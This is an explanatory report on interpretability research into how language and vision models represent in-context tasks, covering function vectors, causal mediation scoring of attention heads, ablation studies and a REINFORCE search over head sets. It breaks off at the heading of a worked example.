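# Selecting and weighting attention-head outputs as task representations

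## Attention heads and task representations

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a trained language or vision model to perform a task specified only by worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with antonyms: after the prompt "vanish → appear, short → tall, increase →", a model continues with "decrease", although the prompt doesn't mention opposites. If the pairs are instead French words with their English translations, the same model produces a translation.

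Something inside the network must therefore differ between an antonym prompt and a translation prompt, and must shape the answer. Since 2023 several research groups have tried to find it, save it as a set of numbers, and insert it into the model when the prompt contains no examples. If the model then completes "increase →" with "decrease", the saved numbers encoded the task. Replacing examples this way would also free up room in the prompt, especially when the examples include images. *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) lists 256 tokens (the units in which a model processes its input) per image for the vision-language model Qwen-VL. Its context holds 8,192 tokens, so 32 images fill it and leave no room for text.

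Much of this work builds the saved representation from the outputs of attention heads. These are small components, and a mid-sized language model has about a thousand of them. It is hard to know which heads to use and how much weight to give each.

### A layer's attention output is a sum over heads

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, holds one vector of numbers for each token position and updates it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is just the token's original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Write $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$ at the last token of the prompt. In the notation that Todd, Li and colleagues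 use in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023),

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{\ell j}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the contribution of the $j$-th of $J$ attention heads.

Attention is the only way information moves from one token position to another. A head computes a value vector from the residual stream at every position. It then averages these vectors, weighting each according to how well its position's content matches a query computed at the current position, and projects the average back up to the width of the residual stream. At the last arrow of the antonym prompt, a head might put most of its weight on the example answers "appear" and "tall", and so bring information computed from them to the arrow. The model also produces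 its next word at the arrow, which is why most methods for language models take head outputs from the last token.

The usual textbook formula hides the sum. It lays the averages from all the heads end to end in one long vector and multiplies that vector by a single output matrix $W^O_\ell$. But one can cut the matrix into $J$ blocks, one per head, and then

$$\text{Concat}(\text{head}_{\ell 1}, \ldots, \text{head}_{\ell J})\, W^O_\ell \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \text{head}_{\ell j} W^O_{\ell j} \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{\ell j}$$

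An attention layer's output is a sum with one term per head, and each term is that head's output multiplied by its slice of the output projection. Every method of selecting or weighting heads relies on this decomposition. A researcher can drop one term, scale it by 0.3 or replace it with a stored vector without changing the other terms in that layer. The outputs of heads in later layers do change, because they are computed from the modified residual stream.

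In this literature, "head output" can mean either the short vector $\text{head}_{\ell j}$ before the projection or the long vector $a_{\ell j}$ after it. In LLaMA 7B, a language model with 32 heads per layer and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the short vector has 128 numbers and the long one has 4,096. The difference hardly matters for a single head because the projection is linear, so averaging or scaling gives the same result before or after it. It matters when adding outputs from different heads, because only the projected vectors share a common space. Before projection, the first number in one head's vector doesn't correspond to the first number in another's.

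### Mean activations

A head's output on one antonym prompt reflects the task, but also the particular words "vanish" and "short", their order, and the query. To wash out the particulars, researchers average the head's output at a fixed position over many prompts that demonstrate the same task $t$:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

A head's mean activation for a task is its output averaged over prompts for that task, though the details vary between papers. Todd and colleagues take the projected output at the last token and average only over prompts that the model answers correctly. In *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (2025), Park, Kim and colleagues take the output before projection, by default over 50 prompts of ten examples each, and call the result a task embedding. In *Finding Visual Task Vectors* (2024), Hojel,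 Bai and colleagues compute a separate mean at every token position, because their image model does not process its patches in sequence and so no "last token" stands out.

Averaging also makes it possible to use more examples than fit in one prompt. Huang and colleagues run the model many times with a few examples each time and average across the runs, so the mean can reflect hundreds of examples.

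### Patching, replacement and addition

Activation patching is the basic tool for finding out what an activation does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input, and then observing the output. In the paper's example, the two prompts are "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves, for example, the output of one layer's MLP, then runs the model on the second prompt with that layer's MLP output replaced by the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the saved output carried information about the landmark. Information about English or about locations in general can't explain the change, because both prompts share it.

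Patching activations from a clean prompt into a corrupted one tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore a behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were *necessary*. Most work on task representations tests sufficiency. Experimenters patch activations from prompts with good examples into a run without such examples, then check whether the model performs the task again. Success does not show that the heads are necessary, because the model might perform the task equally well without them in an ordinary ICL run.

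There are two basic ways to insert a stored representation. Replacement overwrites a head's output with its mean activation. Addition leaves every head alone and adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream:

$$\text{replacement: } a_{\ell j} \leftarrow \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} \qquad\qquad \text{addition: } \mathbf{h}_\ell \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_\ell + v$$

Because the stream is a sum, replacing one head's output is equivalent to adding $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(p)$ to the stream. This added vector depends on the prompt $p$ and cancels the head's own contribution for this query. That is harmless if the head carried only the task, but if it also carried information about the word "increase", that information is lost. Adding the stored vector without this cancellation keeps the information, but the vector then competes with what the heads already contribute.

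Replacement also ties each mean to the head it came from, while an added vector can combine outputs from several heads. Todd and colleagues point out that nearby layers share roughly the same vector space, so it is meaningful to sum head outputs from several layers and add the total at one of those layers. Park and colleagues use a compromise, replacing the head's output with $(1-\alpha)\,a_{\ell j} + \alpha\,\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$. The output is unchanged at $\alpha = 0$ and fully replaced by the mean at $\alpha = 1$.

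### One vector, one layer, one position

Task representations can also be found without looking at heads. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) proposed that during in-context learning, the early layers compress the examples into a single vector $\theta$, and the later layers apply the rule that $\theta$ encodes to the query. They called $\theta$ a task vector, borrowing the name from Ilharco and colleagues, who had used it for directions in a model's *parameter* space. In this report, the term always refers to activations.

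Testing this requires separating the examples from the query, because in a normal run every layer has access to both. Hendel and colleagues first run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer $L$ as $\theta$. The dummy keeps the real query out of $\theta$. They then run the model on only the real query and an arrow, with no examples, and replace the stream at the arrow after layer $L$ with $\theta$. They leave the query word's position unchanged, so later layers can still attend to it. They choose $L$ by trying different layers on a development set. The best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in all the models.

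"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested 18 simple tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the task vector $\theta$ in place of examples in the prompt, the models kept roughly 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10–20% with neither. For antonyms, LLaMA 13B scored 0.19 with no examples, 0.74 with the vector and 0.80 with the examples. In a tougher test, the prompt contained examples that turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, but the vector came from a task that turned them into "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time, which is strong evidence that the vector helps determine which task the model performs.

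But the averages hide some poor results on easy tasks. Pythia 2.8B translated English to Spanish with 0.76 accuracy from examples but only 0.26 from the vector. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, converted letters to lower case perfectly from examples but with only 0.46 accuracy from the vector. Hendel and colleagues tested only single-token answers, and acknowledged that more complex cases may need something more elaborate than one vector. Follow-up work also suggests this, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites gains from combining hidden states across several layers and arrows.

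Todd and colleagues tried something close to the single-vector method and got a much weaker effect. They averaged GPT-J's whole residual stream at one layer over many prompts and added the result to a run without examples. For antonyms, adding it at layer 12 gave 24.3% accuracy. Across six tasks, the method raised average accuracy from 5.5% to 9.5%. The two groups used different tasks and prompt formats, so we can't tell from their results whether overwriting works better than adding.

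What does the single vector contain? Unrolling the sum from the first layer to layer $L$ gives

$$\theta = \mathbf{h}_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big( m_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{\ell j} \Big)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_0$ is the embedding of the arrow. So $\theta$ already includes the output of every head up to layer $L$, each with a weight of exactly one, mixed in with all the MLP outputs. Heads that carried the task and heads that were doing something unrelated go in on equal terms, and heads after layer $L$ do not go in at all. Working with individual heads is a way of unpicking this bundle.

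### Four choices and a very large search space

Anyone who builds a task representation from head outputs has to decide which heads to use, what weight to give each one, which values to insert, and how to insert them.

In a crude check, Park and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on which heads they chose. They picked heads at random and replaced their outputs in a run without examples with outputs from a ten-example run.

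The simplest way to weight the chosen heads is to count them equally. Function vectors, for example, are sums of the mean activations of the few heads that causal mediation (a form of patching) ranks highest. Saglam and colleagues argue that heads are unlikely to contribute equally and that keeping only a small subset may discard minor contributions from the rest, so they learn a real-valued weight for every head. Selecting heads is a special case of weighting them, in which a head mask gives each chosen head a weight of one and every other head a weight of zero.

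The inserted values are nearly always mean activations. In *Where and What Matters*, Ma, Gou and colleagues (2025) argue that a single mean blurs task-specific detail, and they instead choose from several candidate vectors for each head. Huang and colleagues had already separated the choice of location from the choice of value. They define a task vector as a set of values and a set of head locations, and use separate examples to obtain each. Methods then insert the values by replacing the head's output, adding to it, or blending the old and new outputs, as Park and colleagues do.

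There are too many possible subsets of attention heads to search exhaustively. LLaMA 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. Each can be included or excluded, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible subsets, a number with 309 digits. Hojel and colleagues count $2^{512}$ subsets for their image model, which has 512 heads, and call an exhaustive search intractable. Fixing the size of the subset in advance barely helps, since there are more than $10^{23}$ ways to choose just ten heads out of 1,024.

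Testing heads one at a time takes far less compute than testing every subset, since there are 1,024 heads but $2^{1024}$ subsets. The function-vector method selects heads this way, but it can miss heads that work only in combination. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy case in which a component C responds only when A and B are both active. Patching a clean A into a corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted, and patching only B has no effect because A is. A one-at-a-time test would score both at zero, even though patching them together would restore the answer.

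Hojel and colleagues criticize the methods of both Hendel and Todd for this. Their own method samples whole sets of heads and improves the sampling with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes choices more or less likely according to the loss they produce. The other solution is to give each head a continuous weight, so that gradient descent can adjust all 1,024 weights at once.

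## Function vectors: heads scored one at a time by causal mediation

The most direct way to choose heads is to test each one alone. Todd and colleagues take a prompt from which the model can't work out the task, insert one head's mean activation, and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes. They repeat this for every head and build the function vector (FV) from the few with the largest effects.

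### Scoring one head

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate step. Here the cause is the examples in the prompt, the effect is the probability of the correct answer, and the intermediate step is one attention head.

Todd and colleagues first compute each head's mean activation $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ for task $t$ from 100 prompts with ten correct examples each. To make similar prompts that don't reveal the task, they then shuffle the answers among the examples, which keeps the words and layout but breaks the rule linking each pair. For example, "vanish → appear, short → tall, increase →" might become "vanish → tall, short → appear, increase →".

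The model processes each shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ once as it stands, and once more while the mean activation overwrites a single head's output at the last token. Write $f(p)[y]$ for the probability of the correct answer $y$ after prompt $p$. The head's causal indirect effect (CIE) on that prompt is the difference between the two runs:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

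The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of these differences, first over the shuffled prompts $\tilde{P}_t$ for one task and then over all tasks $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \; \operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t} \; \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p})$$

Here is a small example with invented numbers, for one head, two tasks and two shuffled prompts per task:

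| Task | Query | Correct answer's probability | With the head's mean inserted | CIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | increase | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Antonym | hot | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Country–capital | France | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Country–capital | Peru | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

The head averages 0.04 on antonyms and 0.01 on capitals, so its AIE is 0.025.

The highest average indirect effect (AIE) of any head in GPT-J is about 0.053, and the best heads in Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B reach only 0.047 and 0.037. No single head comes close to restoring a task. Most heads have no measurable effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports a histogram of AIE scores that peaks at zero and has a long right tail.

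Scoring is also slow, because every head needs its own run on every shuffled prompt. GPT-J has 448 heads (28 layers of 16). Todd and colleagues used 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, which comes to 201,600 runs.

### Ten heads and one sum

For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues keep the ten heads with the highest AIE. They settled on ten because accuracy on most tasks stopped rising much around that number, though a few tasks kept improving with more. Call this set $\mathcal{A}$. The function vector for task $t$ is the plain sum of the mean activations of the heads in it:

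$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The function vector is added to the residual stream at the last token, after one layer. A layer about a third of the way through the network worked well (layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B).

The set $\mathcal{A}$ does not vary by task, so the same ten heads produce the antonym vector and the English–French vector, and only their mean activations differ. Todd and colleagues defend this choice by breaking the scores down by task and finding the high-scoring heads "fairly consistent" across tasks.

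In GPT-J, these heads lie mostly in the early-middle layers, and in the Llama 2 models mostly in the middle. At the last token, they attend mainly to the answers in the examples ("appear" and "tall" in the antonym prompt), which show what kind of output the task needs.

The location of the high-scoring heads may depend on the scoring set-up. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses much the same method on GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, but inserts the mean head outputs into prompts with no examples instead of shuffled prompts. It finds high-scoring heads from the middle to the late layers. Its tasks also differ, as they all concern negation, so the change of prompt may not be the reason.

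### How well the vector works

Todd and colleagues test the vector in shuffled prompts and in zero-shot prompts, which contain only the query. They count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so an accuracy of 57.5% means that the model with the vector answers 57.5% of those queries correctly. The reported accuracies are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capitals, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

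| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with FV | No examples | No examples, with FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These are large effects for a single added vector, though the shuffled column somewhat overstates them. Shuffled prompts still show what kind of answer is expected (ten capital cities, for instance), and GPT-J answers 39.1% of them correctly without an added vector. Adding the average residual stream at one layer, a cruder method, raises that to 79.5%, although it barely works on zero-shot prompts. Choosing heads helps most when the prompt contains no examples.

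Zero-shot scores also vary widely by task. For GPT-J, the vector scores 83.2% on capitals, 48.2% on antonyms and 19.7% on past tenses. It has little effect on several tasks outside the main six, including synonyms, sentiment and naming an athlete's sport. On 34 additional tasks, the zero-shot average is 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

A function vector also works in prompts formatted differently from those it was extracted from, so it does more than reproduce a prompt format. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors from prompts in one question-and-answer layout and added them to prompts in 20 other layouts. This raised zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. They also tested ordinary sentences. Given 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produces an antonym of x within five tokens 1.5% of the time, and adding the antonym vector raises this to 55.2%.

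### Why the vector isn't a shift in word meaning

A sceptic might suspect that the vector is a simple offset between words, like the well-known finding that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Antonyms rule this out with a short piece of algebra. Suppose that adding a fixed vector $v$ turns the embedding of "big" into that of "small". The relation also runs the other way, so adding $v$ to "small" must give "big":

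$$w_{\text{big}} + v = w_{\text{small}}, \qquad w_{\text{small}} + v = w_{\text{big}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

One antonym vector works in both directions, so later layers must change the query in a way that depends on the query. A fixed offset $v$ between word embeddings couldn't map each word to the other unless $v$ were zero and the two words had the same embedding. The effect of depth also fits this explanation. Adding the vector works in the early and middle layers but fails sharply about two thirds of the way through the network, presumably because too few layers remain to carry out the task.

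The vector contains some information about likely answers. When Todd and colleagues ran the plural vector directly through the model's output layer, the top words were plural nouns such as "cards" and "stocks". They then built substitute vectors that gave the same probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The substitute reached 29.0% on capitals, compared with 83.2% for the real vector, but did nearly as well on French translation (42.0% compared with 44.7%). Promoting the right vocabulary therefore explains part of the effect, and how much it explains depends on the task.

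Function vectors can sometimes be combined by arithmetic. For example, one can start with the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", add the one for "copy the last item", and subtract the one for "copy the first item". In GPT-J, the result gives the capital of the *last* country 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the vector extracted for that task and 32% for ten worked examples. The same arithmetic with French translation succeeds only 6% of the time.

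### FV heads and induction heads

These results show that the chosen heads are sufficient, but not that they are necessary when the model is given real examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this by disabling the heads.

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which earlier work had credited with in-context learning. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes the model more likely to repeat that token. If a text has mentioned "Ada Harlow", an induction head promotes "Harlow" the next time "Ada" appears. Yin and Steinhardt measure this on sequences of 50 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. A head's induction score is the share of its attention that it places on the token that followed the current token's first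 occurrence.

They computed both scores for every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. Their FV score is the AIE, measured on 37 tasks with 100 prompts each. They define FV heads and induction heads as the top 2% of heads on the corresponding score.

In seven of the 12 models the two groups share no heads, and in the other five they overlap by 5–15%. But a typical FV head still has a higher induction score than 90–95% of the heads in its model. Todd and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-J, where three of the ten chosen heads also behaved like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

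This correlation matters for ablation, which disables heads to measure their effect on accuracy. Disabling the top induction heads also disables some heads with fairly high FV scores, so a drop in accuracy could come from losing either kind. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the experiment twice, first disabling the top 1–20% of heads by each score, then doing the same but sparing any head in the top 2% on the *other* score. They disabled a head by replacing its output with its average over the whole task dataset, which removes its information about the current prompt. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured the effect of disabling them on 19 others.

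Without the exclusion, disabling either induction heads or FV heads hurt accuracy, and disabling FV heads hurt it more. The gap widened when disabling one group spared the heads in the other. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then did about as little harm as disabling random heads, while disabling FV heads still hurt accuracy substantially. The two groups mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

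This is the best evidence that AIE finds heads the model uses. The held-out tasks strengthen this evidence, because the heads mattered on tasks that weren't used to select them.

Yin and Steinhardt attribute earlier work's emphasis on induction heads mainly to how it measured in-context learning. Earlier studies used the improvement in next-word prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text. On that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrinks with size. Getting better at predicting a long document seems to be a different skill from learning a task from ten examples.

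Yin and Steinhardt used saved copies of the Pythia models from different points in training to track how the heads develop. Induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads around step 16,000. Many FV heads start with high induction scores that fall as their FV scores rise, and no head makes the opposite change. One explanation is that learning induction helps the model develop the FV mechanism. But some FV heads never had high induction scores, and Yin and Steinhardt did not test whether FV heads would still form if induction heads were suppressed during training.

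Low FV scores for individual heads evidently don't imply a weak function vector. Llama 2 7B had very low scores compared with most of the other models, yet adding its function vector to shuffled prompts still recovered most of the lost accuracy. Pythia 2.8B was the only model whose vector failed to do this.

### One vector per prompt

A mean over 100 prompts says little about how a single prompt produces its task representation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, skip the averaging. They choose FV heads by AIE as before, but sum those heads' outputs on one prompt $p$ and add the result with a multiplier $\alpha$:

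$$v(p) = \sum_{(\ell,j) \in \mathcal{A}} a_{\ell j}(p), \qquad \mathbf{h}_\ell \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_\ell + \alpha\, v(p)$$

They try many layers and multipliers and report the best accuracy. The multipliers range up to 30 for two of the Gemma 2 models and up to 4 for the two smallest Llama models.

Blocking the last token's attention to all examples but one, then extracting a vector from that run, shows what that example contributes. A weighted sum of these single-example vectors comes close to the full vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The weights depend only on an example's position, so the same weights work for a whole batch of prompts.

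The heads also attend more to informative examples, so their outputs already give those examples more weight. In a past-tense task, "make → made" is unambiguous, but "let → let" could also illustrate plain copying. In prompts with ten examples, three of them unambiguous, those three received 61% of the FV heads' attention to examples. The figure fell to 32%, roughly their share of the prompt, when the experimenters blocked attention between examples.

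Wang and colleagues use many more heads than Todd and colleagues in relation to the size of the model:

| Model | All heads | FV heads | Share | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 448 | 10 | 2.2% | Todd and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% | Todd and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% | Todd and colleagues |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% | Todd and colleagues |
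| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% | Todd and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | 208 | 20 | 9.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 672 | 20 | 3.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1,472 | 70 | 4.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 20 | 3.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 50 | 7.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1,024 | 50 | 4.9% | Wang and colleagues |

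AIE ranks the heads but doesn't determine how many to select, and the numbers chosen follow no obvious rule. Gemma 2 9B has three times as many heads as Gemma 2 2B, but 20 are selected in each. Llama 3.2 3B has exactly as many heads as Gemma 2 9B, but 50 are selected.

### Separate heads for each visual relation

Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, drop the shared head set. They work with two vision-language models, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Each prompt shows four pictures, each with a pair of objects in the same relation (such as one above the other), then a fifth picture and the name of one object in it. The model must name the object that has the same relation to the named object.

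Fu and colleagues pair the named object with others in the same picture, so that "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" each appear once across the four examples. They do this instead of shuffling answers, which wouldn't quite work here because each answer has to be an object in its own picture. They then compute AIE and take the top ten heads separately for each relation.

Accuracy peaked with about 6 to 12 heads and then fell, whereas Todd and colleagues had seen it level off. Extra heads can evidently lower accuracy when each is added to the sum at full weight.

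The gains from the plain vector are modest. On pictures of objects that hadn't appeared in the extraction data, it raised Qwen3-VL from 21.3% with four examples to 23.3%, and OpenFlamingo from 9.4% to 11%. Fu and colleagues then trained the vector's values on 1,000 pictures with known answers, leaving the model unchanged. Qwen3-VL rose to 72.2%, but OpenFlamingo reached only 13.6%.

In the Qwen3-VL result, the trained vector still enters at one layer and one position, so a vector inserted there can carry far more task information than the sum of ten mean activations did. The comparison is uneven, because training used 1,000 labelled answers and the trained vector is no longer a combination of head outputs. But the result suggests that better ways of choosing and weighting heads could improve on the plain sum, at least in this model.

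In OpenFlamingo the vectors for the four relations are nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.90 or more, so the vector for "above" probably carries little information that the vector for "below" lacks. In Qwen3-VL the similarity between the "above" and "below" vectors is 0.01.

### Independence, equal weights and a single layer

The method assumes that a head's individual effect is a good guide to its value in a group. AIE misses heads that work only in combination, and it doesn't detect when two heads supply the same information. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) compares AIE with layer-wise relevance propagation, a gradient-based method that traces the answer's score backwards through the whole network in one pass. The experiments used written instructions such as "Find the antonym" instead of examples, and 20 heads in each of three models.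 Relevance propagation raised accuracy by up to 0.194 and processed samples about 500 times faster.

Pham and colleagues suggest that AIE does worse than the gradient-based method because it evaluates each head in isolation. Their results point at least as much to the use of one set of heads for all tasks. When they chose heads separately for each task, AIE did about as well as the gradient-based method. With one set for all tasks, only the gradient-based heads could produce capitalization or translation. Averaging over tasks would explain this. A head that raises the correct answer's probability by 0.20 on one of 18 tasks, and does nothing on the rest, has an AIE of only 0.011, so it would rank below a head that adds 0.02 on every task.

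Equal weighting is also crude. The lowest-ranked head on the list counts as much as the top one, while the head ranked just below it is left out entirely. Equal weighting also rules out negative weights, which might suit some heads. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found task-sensitive heads in three Pythia models that push against the correct answer, and disabling them raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Wang chose candidate heads by a criterion other than AIE, so the top ten in GPT-J may contain no such heads.

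The last assumption is that the outputs of all the selected heads can be added at one layer. One of GPT-J's ten selected heads is in layer 24, but the method adds its output at layer 9, where the model would never normally receive it. Todd and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding each head's mean activation at its own layer instead. In zero-shot prompts, the results were about the same for most of the six tasks, worse for French translation and better for past tenses. Pham and colleagues found a clearer difference with instructions. Inserting each head's mean at its original place gave higher accuracy than adding the single sum in all three models, by as much as 0.156, and removed the need to search for the best layer.

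## Visual task vectors: a REINFORCE search over sets of heads

Hojel and colleagues score sets of heads instead of single heads, so their search can find heads that help only in combination. They developed the search in 2024 for an image model, and Huang and colleagues later adapted it to models that handle both images and text.

### Prompting an image model

*Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting* (Bar, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the image model, MAE-VQGAN, which was built to fill in missing parts of pictures. Its prompt is one picture divided into a 2×2 grid. The top row shows an example, such as a photo of a dog on the left and a mask of the dog's outline on the right. The bottom-left cell holds a new photo (the query), and the bottom-right cell is blank. If the model fills the blank with a mask of the new photo's main object, it has inferred the task from the example.

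The model combines a masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct pictures from a fraction of their patches, with the codebook of VQGAN, an image generator. The codebook is a vocabulary of visual tokens. The model predicts a codebook entry for each missing patch, and VQGAN's decoder turns the predicted entries into pixels.

Ordinary photographs don't look like grids of examples, so Bar and colleagues trained the model on 88,645 figures from computer-vision papers, many of which show images next to processed versions of them. They measured segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area where the predicted and true masks overlap divided by the total area the two cover. On the four splits of a standard dataset, the model scored 0.02 to 0.07 after training on photographs alone and 0.24 to 0.30 after training on the figures.

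MAE-VQGAN has 24 encoder layers and 8 decoder layers, each with 16 heads. Each cell of the grid contains 49 patches. The encoder processes only the visible patches, and the decoder adds placeholder tokens for the blank cell. The model also has one extra token, CLS, that belongs to no patch.

Hojel and colleagues ran the model on 100 complete prompts per task and averaged every head's output at every token. They then removed the prompt's top row, leaving only the query and the blank cell. This cut the computation by 22.5%, but the model now had to get the task from the inserted averages. They tested four tasks: segmentation, brightening a darkened photo, colorizing a grey one, and in-painting (restoring a missing square).

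### A score for "taskness"

Before searching, Hojel and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs differ between tasks but stay similar within each task. Write $h^i[e]$ for the $e$-th number in the output at position $i$, where a position means one head at one token. With $n$ tasks, the score is

$$\rho(i) = \frac{\sum_{e} \mathrm{Var}_{\text{all tasks}}\big(h^i[e]\big)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{e} \mathrm{Var}_{\text{task } j}\big(h^i[e]\big)}$$

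Suppose a head's output is a single number that averages 5 on segmentation prompts and 1 on colorization prompts, with a variance of 0.5 within each task. The variance over both tasks together is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, so the score is 4.5 / 0.5 = 9. A head with the same average on both tasks would score 1.

The published scores, which range from 0.02 to 2.17, don't quite fit this formula. The variance over all tasks together can't be smaller than the average variance within tasks, so no score should fall below 1. Presumably the numerator actually used was only the variance between the task averages, which would give 8 and 0 in the example.

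The outputs of the highest-scoring head, in the second decoder layer, form clear clusters by task. Their silhouette score is 0.36, compared with −0.05 for the lowest-scoring head (1 means perfectly separated clusters, and 0 means overlapping ones).

But a head's output can vary with the task without causing the model to perform it. Segmentation masks contain far fewer colours than photographs, so a head that only tracks colour would also score highly. Inserting means at the highest-scoring positions gave a segmentation mIoU of 0.150, compared with 0.170 for random positions, and also did worse than random on the other three tasks. This is evidence against choosing heads by how well their outputs cluster. Hojel and colleagues used the score mainly to build intuition and selected heads with a search.

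### A switch for every position

The search gives each position $i$ a switch $b_i$. If $b_i = 1$, the mean activation replaces the head's output there, and if $b_i = 0$, the output stays the same. Each switch is an independent random variable that equals 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta_i) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$, where $\theta_i$ is a learned logit. The full list of switches $b$ is a head mask extended to cover token positions.

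A separate switch for each token in each head would require almost 32,000 switches. Hojel and colleagues therefore grouped the tokens within each head into the CLS token, the query's 49 patches, and the blank cell's 49 placeholders, with one switch per group. The encoder has no placeholders, so each encoder head has two switches and each decoder head has three, for a total of 1,152.

The aim is to find logits that minimize the expected loss over random masks. If $\ell(b)$ is the loss when the experimenter inserts the means that mask $b$ selects, then

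$$L(\theta) = \sum_{b} p_\theta(b)\,\ell(b)$$

The sum has $2^{1152}$ terms, so nobody can compute it directly. Nor can ordinary backpropagation adjust a switch that is either on or off. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, gets around both problems. Differentiate the sum, then use the fact that $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_b \ell(b)\,\nabla p_\theta(b) = \sum_b p_\theta(b)\,\ell(b)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(b) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim p_\theta}\big[\ell(b)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(b)\big]$$

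The gradient is now an average over masks drawn from the current distribution, and a few hundred samples can estimate it. For independent switches the remaining factor is simple:

$$\log p_\theta(b) = \sum_i \big[\, b_i \log \sigma(\theta_i) + (1-b_i)\log(1-\sigma(\theta_i)) \,\big] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(b)}{\partial \theta_i} = b_i - \sigma(\theta_i)$$

The gradient estimate for each logit is the average of $\ell(b)\,(b_i - \sigma(\theta_i))$ over the sampled masks. This requires only the value of the loss, so the experimenter can score the finished picture without differentiating through the network.

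### One update by hand

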